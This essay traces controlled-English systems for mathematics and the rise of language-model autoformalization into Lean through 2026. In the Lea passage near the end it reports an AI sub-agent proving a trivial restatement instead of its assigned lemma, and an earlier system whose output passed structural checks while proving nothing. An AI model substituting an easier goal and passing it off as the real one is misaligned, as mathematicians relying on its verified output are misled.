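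De Lon, Koepke and Lorenzen (2020), in *Interpreting Mathematical Texts in Naproche-SAD*, report that they could generate correct Lean code from statements like their main example, Euclid's lemma: if p is prime and p divides m · n, then p divides m or p divides n. They suggest using this to write readable fabstracts. They presented the work on 28 July at CICM (2020), which lists it with a second title, "From LaTeX to Lean with a controlled natural language". Three days later Marasingha (2020), in *Natural language translation*, asked Lean's users about work of this kind. A reply linked to De Lon's code, naproche-cic, and described it as a working but experimental translation into Lean.

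Naproche-CIC thus covered the step after the parse tree, at least for statements, but translating proofs was still only an idea. Euclid's lemma is an easy test because all its variables are natural numbers and it involves no structures. The hard part of Hales's plan was to state research mathematics, with its groups, schemes and manifolds, and success with one lemma about primes is little evidence that the system could do that. The group listed conversions between number types as unfinished work.

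### Parser code or a grammar

Han had followed the method of Naproche-SAD, which other researchers were by then unhappy with. Schaefer, Amann and Kohlhase wrote in *Prototyping Controlled Mathematical Languages in Jupyter Notebooks* that ForTheL had found a "sweet spot" between what authors can express and what a computer can parse, but that its handmade Haskell combinators were "hard to maintain and even harder to extend". The grammar in such a program exists only as Haskell code, so anyone who wants to add a kind of sentence has to know Haskell and understand how the existing parsers interact. This criticism of ForTheL's parser also applies to Colada's, although Han's markup let people add phrases without changing the code.

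Michael Kohlhase's group in Erlangen wrote the grammar as a separate set of rules in Ranta's Grammatical Framework, which did the parsing. A second set of rules gives the meaning of each part of the parse tree. For instance, "every integer" becomes a function that takes a property p and returns ∀x (integer(x) → p(x)). Applied to the property "even", it gives ∀x (integer(x) → even(x)), the false but grammatical claim that every integer is even.

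Their version of ForTheL had 39 types of node and just over 50 grammar rules. It could translate two example files from SAD, without the proofs, and unlike ForTheL it rejected bad English such as "S are a sets". It also made mistakes. "If the square of some integer N is even then N is even" came out as

(∃v ( int(v) ∧ even(square(v)) )) → even(N)

In this formula, the second N no longer refers to the same integer as the first. The formula means that if some integer has an even square, then every N is even.

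A more serious difficulty for Hales's purposes is that the vocabulary had to be complete before the parser started. Hales needed a vocabulary that could grow as a document introduced new words. Schaefer and colleagues' grammar is easier to maintain, but they described the problem of handling such words as unsolved in their system.

De Lon published a later system, Naproche-ZF, in 2024. Its grammar combines fixed rules for phrases and sentences with a changeable vocabulary (De Lon 2025, *Naproche-ZF*). The program collects the vocabulary from the definitions in the text. It takes the noun "matrix over", followed by a slot, from "A is a matrix over k iff ..." and guesses the plural "matrices". It takes an adjective from "x is δ-close iff ...". Writers don't have to declare plurals by hand, as they do in ForTheL.

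Naproche-ZF also enforces agreement between singular and plural, which affects meaning. Without it, "the maximum of x and y is smaller than z" could mean either that the larger of the two numbers is smaller than z, or that "the maximum of x" and "y" are both smaller than z. The singular verb rules out the second reading.

De Lon also complains that combinators can be slow. Suppose two alternatives both begin with a noun phrase and only the second fits. A parser that backtracks reads the noun phrase, fails, returns to the start and reads it again. If the noun phrase contains another of the same kind, the parser reads the inner one four times, and at ten levels of nesting it reads the innermost 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. Naproche-ZF uses Earley's algorithm, which avoids this repetition by keeping a record of every partial reading. Its running time grows at worst with the cube of the text's length,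 so a text twice as long takes at most about eight times as long. Careful programmers can avoid much of the backtracking, and Han gives no timings, so there is no sign that speed held Colada back.

Both systems address only the English half of Colada's problem. Kohlhase's group translated its ForTheL into first-order logic, and Naproche-ZF checks its proofs against set theory.

### What became of Colada

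Hales also wrote an abstract on the language for the 2020 Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Theorem Proving (AITP). The organizers planned a session on Formal Abstracts and moved the meeting to September because of the coronavirus travel bans (ILLC 2020). The project kept its work on the language in a public repository, CNL-CIC, named after the calculus of inductive constructions.

On the morning of Hales's Harvard talk in February 2021, Huỳnh (2021), a newcomer to the Lean chat, asked in *is formal abstracts maintained* whether anyone still maintained Formal Abstracts. Huỳnh wrote that the project seemed inactive, "but it gets mentioned often". Kevin Buzzard replied that, as he understood it, Hales had been thinking hard about controlled natural language because he wanted it to be the language of his database. In the meantime, Buzzard said, the developers of mathlib, Lean's main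 library, were formalizing the definitions needed to state modern theorems.

That division of labour was awkward for Colada, because a formal abstract in controlled English would need those definitions as much as one in Lean would, and mathlib's contributors were writing them in Lean. They were also learning how much skill this took. Buzzard said that the definition of a scheme had come after several years of hard thought and several wrong turns, most of them his own. For discrete valuation rings, a basic concept of number theory, he had found eleven definitions on Wikipedia and had to choose one. He thought newcomers were in no position to make good definitions, a problem of judgement that a friendlier syntax would not have solved.

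Mathlib had a small counterpart to Formal Abstracts, a "roadmap" directory of statements without proofs. Reid Barton had used it to record what he thought was the right way to set up paracompact spaces, a notion from topology, and another contributor later followed his plan. Otherwise the directory had not changed for a year, and Rob Lewis, one of the library's maintainers, was tempted to delete it. People who knew Lean could add statements there without controlled English, but they added very few. This suggests that syntax was not the main reason collections of unproved statements failed to grow.

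In October 2021, when Teixeira asked whether outsiders could experiment with Hales's language or contribute to it, Commelin replied with only a link to CNL-CIC. Han's parser never had a numbered release. Four years later, Cerna and colleagues gave an overview of controlled natural language in formal mathematics with ten entries, from Mizar to Verbose Lean, but did not include Colada or Formal Abstracts.

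## Controlled English and machine translation into formal mathematics, 2017 to 2026

While Hales's group was writing a grammar, other researchers were training programs on examples of mathematical text and its formal translation. This kind of automatic translation is usually called autoformalization. A grammar-based parser stops at any sentence its rules don't cover, and the author has to reword it. A learned translator accepts ordinary prose and almost always returns a result, but it may be a well-formed statement with a different meaning from the original.

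Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, discusses the sentence "every number is not even". For integers, Lean would accept either of these as a translation:

```
∀ n : ℤ, ¬ Even n
¬ ∀ n : ℤ, Even n
```

The upper line means that no integer is even, which is false. The lower line means that not every integer is even, which is true, because 3 is odd. Suppose an author believes the upper claim, and a program returns the lower one with a proof. Lean accepts the proof, so the author has a verified proof of a theorem they never meant to state.

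Ranta asked people what the sentence means and found that they disagree. The designer of a controlled language can choose one meaning or ban the phrase. Handwritten rules can also be wrong, as with the Erlangen group's sentence about "the square of some integer N". But a wrong rule produces the same error every time, so someone can find and fix it.

### From statistical parsing to language models

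Hales's work supplied early training material. In 2017 Cezary Kaliszyk, Josef Urban and Jiří Vyskočil trained a statistical parser on the formal Kepler proof so that it could choose the most likely reading of an ambiguous statement. A year later Kaliszyk, Urban and Qingxiang Wang published experiments with neural networks that translate into the language of Mizar. Formal Abstracts was meant to supply training material on a much larger scale.

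By 2022 a general-purpose language model could do some of this translation after seeing a few examples. In *A chat interface for formalizing theorem statements*, Azerbayev (2022) announced a tool built with Edward Ayers on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The user typed a theorem in English, the tool sent it to Codex with some worked examples, and the user could reply with corrections. Azerbayev estimated that the tool translated about 25 percent of exercises from undergraduate textbooks correctly on the first try and about 75 percent after further suggestions. In one attempt, which amused Mario Carneiro, the model tried to reach infinity by repeatedly adding one.

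The suggestions helped a lot, but only someone who could read Lean well enough to spot the errors could make them. Hales had wanted controlled English for people without that skill. According to *GFLean*, another group using the same model got 65 percent of 120 statements right by choosing worked examples to suit each statement.

### Whole books and long proofs

Hales (2026) calls autoformalization "a practical reality" and the realization of a dream that many in the field had held for years, in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post published on 9 October 2026 on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. He describes a process in which AI takes a paper as a PDF or TeX file and outputs a formal proof. Authors can write the paper as they always have, whereas they would have had to write differently to use Colada.

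The table shows five of the milestones he lists. Some details of the last one come from Bailey (2026), *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*.

| Date | Source text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Prime number theorem | The company Math Inc. formalized it with AI, and people gave guidance when the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Munkres's topology textbook | Urban reported 130,000 lines in two weeks, covering large parts of the book, in a proof assistant based on set theory |
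| March 2026 | Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | Math Inc. produced about 500,000 lines, which pruning reduced to about 200,000 |
| May 2026 | 26 mathematics textbooks | Researchers at Meta formalized a large part of them |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic's Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems |

Before pruning, the 24-dimensional proof was about as long as the formal Kepler proof, which had taken 20 work years. Kevin Buzzard was leading his own project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which was expected to take at least five years. He said the AI's output was now robust enough for others to build on, and he expects the same techniques to find errors in published mathematics and reduce referees' work. Hales also quotes a magazine's report that Jesse Han, who wrote Colada's parser, sees large-scale formalization as "the beginning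 of a revolutionary transformation in mathematics".

Results on single statements look less impressive. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) gives 71.4 percent as the best result for translating theorems of Euclidean geometry into Lean. People had already formalized everything those theorems depend on: points and lines, derived notions such as angles, and the supporting lemmas. Min and colleagues argue that formalizing this background is the real challenge and that no current method attempts it. The second claim is now out of date, because the textbook projects on Hales's list include topology, and a topology textbook consists largely of definitions and lemmas about them.

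They also describe how experts prepared for the formalization of the prime number theorem by writing a "blueprint", which broke the proof into small lemmas and recorded which ones depended on which. An AI agent then translated and proved the lemmas in order. The work took three weeks, while an earlier formalization by people had taken a year and a half. Blueprints read more like formal language than like a textbook, so they resemble controlled English without the exact grammar. Mathematicians were willing to write them, at least when a machine would then complete the formalization.

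Lean's library, mathlib, has also grown, from about 140,000 theorems and 76,000 definitions in March 2024 to what Hales now puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Formal Abstracts had lacked definitions more than anything else, so a similar project starting today would have much less to build.

### GFLean, a translator without machine learning

Work on grammars went on at a much smaller scale. Shashank Pathak's program GFLean, which formalized 42 of 62 textbook statements, uses only handwritten rules. They work in four steps:

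1. A grammar written in Grammatical Framework turns the English into a tree.
2. The program simplifies the tree. It names anything unnamed and moves descriptions after their nouns, so that "odd integer x" becomes "integer x such that x is odd".
3. It converts the result into a tree for Lean. Nouns such as "integer" become types, and adjectives such as "odd" become assumptions.
4. Another grammar prints this tree as Lean code.

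GFLean translates English all the way into a Lean statement, while Han's instructions for Colada stopped at the parse tree. GFLean can use such a simple rule for types and assumptions partly because its vocabulary is tiny, with 8 entries that behave like nouns and 11 that behave like adjectives.

The other 20 statements needed a larger vocabulary or kinds of sentence that GFLean doesn't support, such as those with late quantifiers and donkey sentences. The standard example of a donkey sentence is "If a farmer owns a donkey, he beats it", where "it" refers back to an unspecified donkey. The Erlangen group's sentence about the integer N has the same structure. Users can't fill these gaps because the grammar is fixed before the program starts.

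Even the 42 successes needed some rewording by hand. In one exercise, a and c are odd integers, and the claim is that ab + ac is even for every integer b. GFLean's language can't say that "a and c" are odd, so the input reads "Assume a is an odd integer and c is an odd integer". The phrase "for every integer b" also moves to the front. Tidied up a little, the output is:

`example (a c : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hc : Odd c) : ∀ b : ℤ, Even (a * b + a * c) := sorry`

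The translation is accurate, but the original statement is false. If a and c are both 1 and b is 2, then ab + ac is 3, which is odd. The intended expression was probably ab + bc, which is always even and appears in a nearly identical example of Ranta's. GFLean translates only statements, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, so nobody had to try to prove this one. Van Doorn feared this kind of mistake, which accurate translation cannot prevent.

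### Checking what a formal statement means

There is no reliable automatic way to check that a model's translation preserves the original meaning. Researchers can compare the translation with a formal version written by a person, but the human versions also contain many mistakes. Min and colleagues cite corrections to 118 of the 371 problems in ProofNet and at least 58 of the 672 in PutnamBench, both standard test sets.

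Even with a correct version to compare against, a program needs a way to tell whether two formal statements mean the same thing. Requiring identical text is too strict, because it would treat "P holds for every n" and "there is no n for which P fails" as different. Accepting any two statements that Lean can prove imply each other is far too loose. Any two true theorems imply each other once both have proofs, so 1 + 1 = 2 would count as the same statement as Fermat's Last Theorem.

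A compromise is to allow only simple, automatic proof steps. One such checker, BEq+, is right 98 percent of the time when it labels two statements equivalent, but it identifies only 48.3 percent of equivalent pairs. It can also wrongly match easy statements, such as n · 1 = n and n + 0 = n. A new theorem usually has no human version to compare with.

Many researchers therefore ask a language model to translate the formal code back into English and judge whether the result matches the original. This is convenient but gives no guarantee, because the model can also make mistakes when translating back.

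Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks. In the first, a person has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and the AI only has to find a proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing the meaning. They find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof that came with it. The Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the written argument is sound, though it can still show that the theorem is true if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean.

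They also prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This result concerns the worst cases, so models could still translate most papers well. Well-designed controlled English has no such ambiguities, but anyone translating an existing paper into it still has to resolve the paper's ambiguities.

Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, mention an earlier system that lacked the library theory it needed and produced a result that passed every structural check while "establishing nothing mathematically". Their own system, Lea, lets mathematicians direct an AI agent as it works in Lean. One of its sub-agents proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target, and the mathematician had to correct it.

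Lea deals with this by separating machine checks from human review. An author marks a theorem in an ordinary LaTeX document, and the agent formalizes it. The label "verified" means the proof establishes the Lean statement and uses only permitted axioms. Another label, "audited", means a mathematician has reviewed the result. Only a person can set it, and the software removes it if the annotation, the Lean code or anything the code depends on changes.

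Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, also advises testing AI-written code before relying on it. OpenAI had released 722 papers the month before, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code, and nobody had yet systematically tested that code. The post still treats Lean code as some evidence. Three of the papers contained a sign error, and none of those three included Lean code.

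### Controlled English between people and models

Controlled English may have a new use in auditing formal statements, since a mathematician has to read a statement to audit it. In their 2025 survey, Cerna and colleagues suggest it could also serve as a structured interface between formal systems and language models. They also list open problems. Most controlled languages for mathematics exist in only one or two natural languages. Researchers need ways to present the same proof in more or less detail while keeping it checkable, and a reliable way to turn the output of automatic provers into text people can follow.

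In Mizaproche, a project of Carneiro, De Lon, Koepke, Urban and Atle Hahn, a model would turn ordinary prose into controlled English, and a conventional program would translate the controlled English into formal mathematics. The model could still change the meaning, but a mathematician could look for changes by comparing the two English texts.

As of October 2025, the project also planned to translate Mizar's whole library into Naproche-style English from which a program could recover the original Mizar. The translation would give controlled English the large library it has always lacked, and give models a large set of matching texts to learn from.

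Ranta's Informath works in the opposite direction, from formal code to English. *GFLean* described the idea in 2024. A model translates a sentence into Lean, a program with fixed rules translates the Lean back into English, and the author checks whether the two English sentences mean the same thing. The author doesn't need to read Lean, and the translation back into English doesn't use a second model that could introduce errors.

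Informath starts from Dedukti, a very simple logical language into which other programs can convert Lean, Rocq and Agda. A table supplies words for each formal concept, such as "X divides Y" or "Y is divisible by X". The program first builds a plain sentence and then looks for better ones. For example, it can turn "for all natural numbers n, n is even or n is odd" into "every natural number is even or odd". The program may use only wordings that its own rules would translate back to the plain sentence. In Ranta's notation, for a plain sentence t,

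NLG(t) ⊆ { t′ : semantics(t′) = t }

where NLG(t) is the set of wordings the program generates. There are often thousands, and it ranks them by length, complexity and ambiguity. It avoids "every number is not even" entirely, and writes "no number is even" or "it is not the case that every number is even", depending on the formula.

Informath produces its best English from code that people wrote directly in Dedukti. Code converted from Lean is often so large and complicated that the English is worse. For a textbook on homotopy type theory, a branch of logic and topology, the automatically converted code was so complex that Ranta's team did the conversion by hand instead. Informath's treatment of proofs is also unfinished.

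The table of words also needs checking. If it linked the word "prime" to a definition that counted 1 as a prime number, the English would look normal but be wrong. A careful reader therefore has to check the definitions too, including the ones they depend on. Ranta thinks models could write these tables and people could check them, which is at least a limited job. He gives no figures for how many mistranslations readers catch by this method.

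The same rules can also produce training data, since they can generate English versions of every formal statement with almost no extra work. Ranta reports that these pairs of formal and English statements clearly improved a small language model's translations into Agda. But he expects such data to matter less as AI agents that write and test code take over autoformalization.

### Does anyone still need a controlled language?

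The case against is much stronger than it was in 2019. Hales wanted to spare mathematicians from writing Lean, and models now write it from ordinary papers. Often there is also very little for a person to check. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem itself fits in one:

`theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`

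A mathematician could learn to read that in a few minutes, and designing a controlled language to avoid it would be a waste of effort.

Much of modern mathematics takes a lot of formal code just to state. Kenny Lau's partial statement of the local Langlands correspondence for tori took over 3,000 lines. If a model had written them, somebody would still have to check that they described the right objects. Readable, exact English would help most with statements like this, which Formal Abstracts set out to collect.

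Mathematicians seem to want to stay involved. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which 81.7 percent of the students and researchers surveyed preferred full or partial human control over formalization. This supports tools like Lea more than it supports controlled English, because Lea's users work with ordinary LaTeX and Lean, without an intermediate language.

Farmer argues that even if every translation were perfect, proofs in controlled English would still be written to certify theorems, while most readers want to understand them. He considers proving theorems in controlled English "just an instance of the standard approach", in which a proof assistant checks every detail and the English is only a notation for formal expressions. He expects programs to turn formal proofs into controlled English fairly easily, but thinks these readers need what he calls autoexplanation, which he expects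 to be much harder than autoformalization.

For proofs, he is probably right. Ranta notes that a formal proof is typically 10 to 20 times as long as the informal one, so a readable version would have to leave out at least 90 percent of it, and choosing what to leave out takes more than grammar. The objection is much weaker for statements. Someone checking a formal definition wants to know exactly what it says, with nothing left out, and more familiar notation helps with that. Farmer names Naproche as a notable exception to his criticism of proof assistants.
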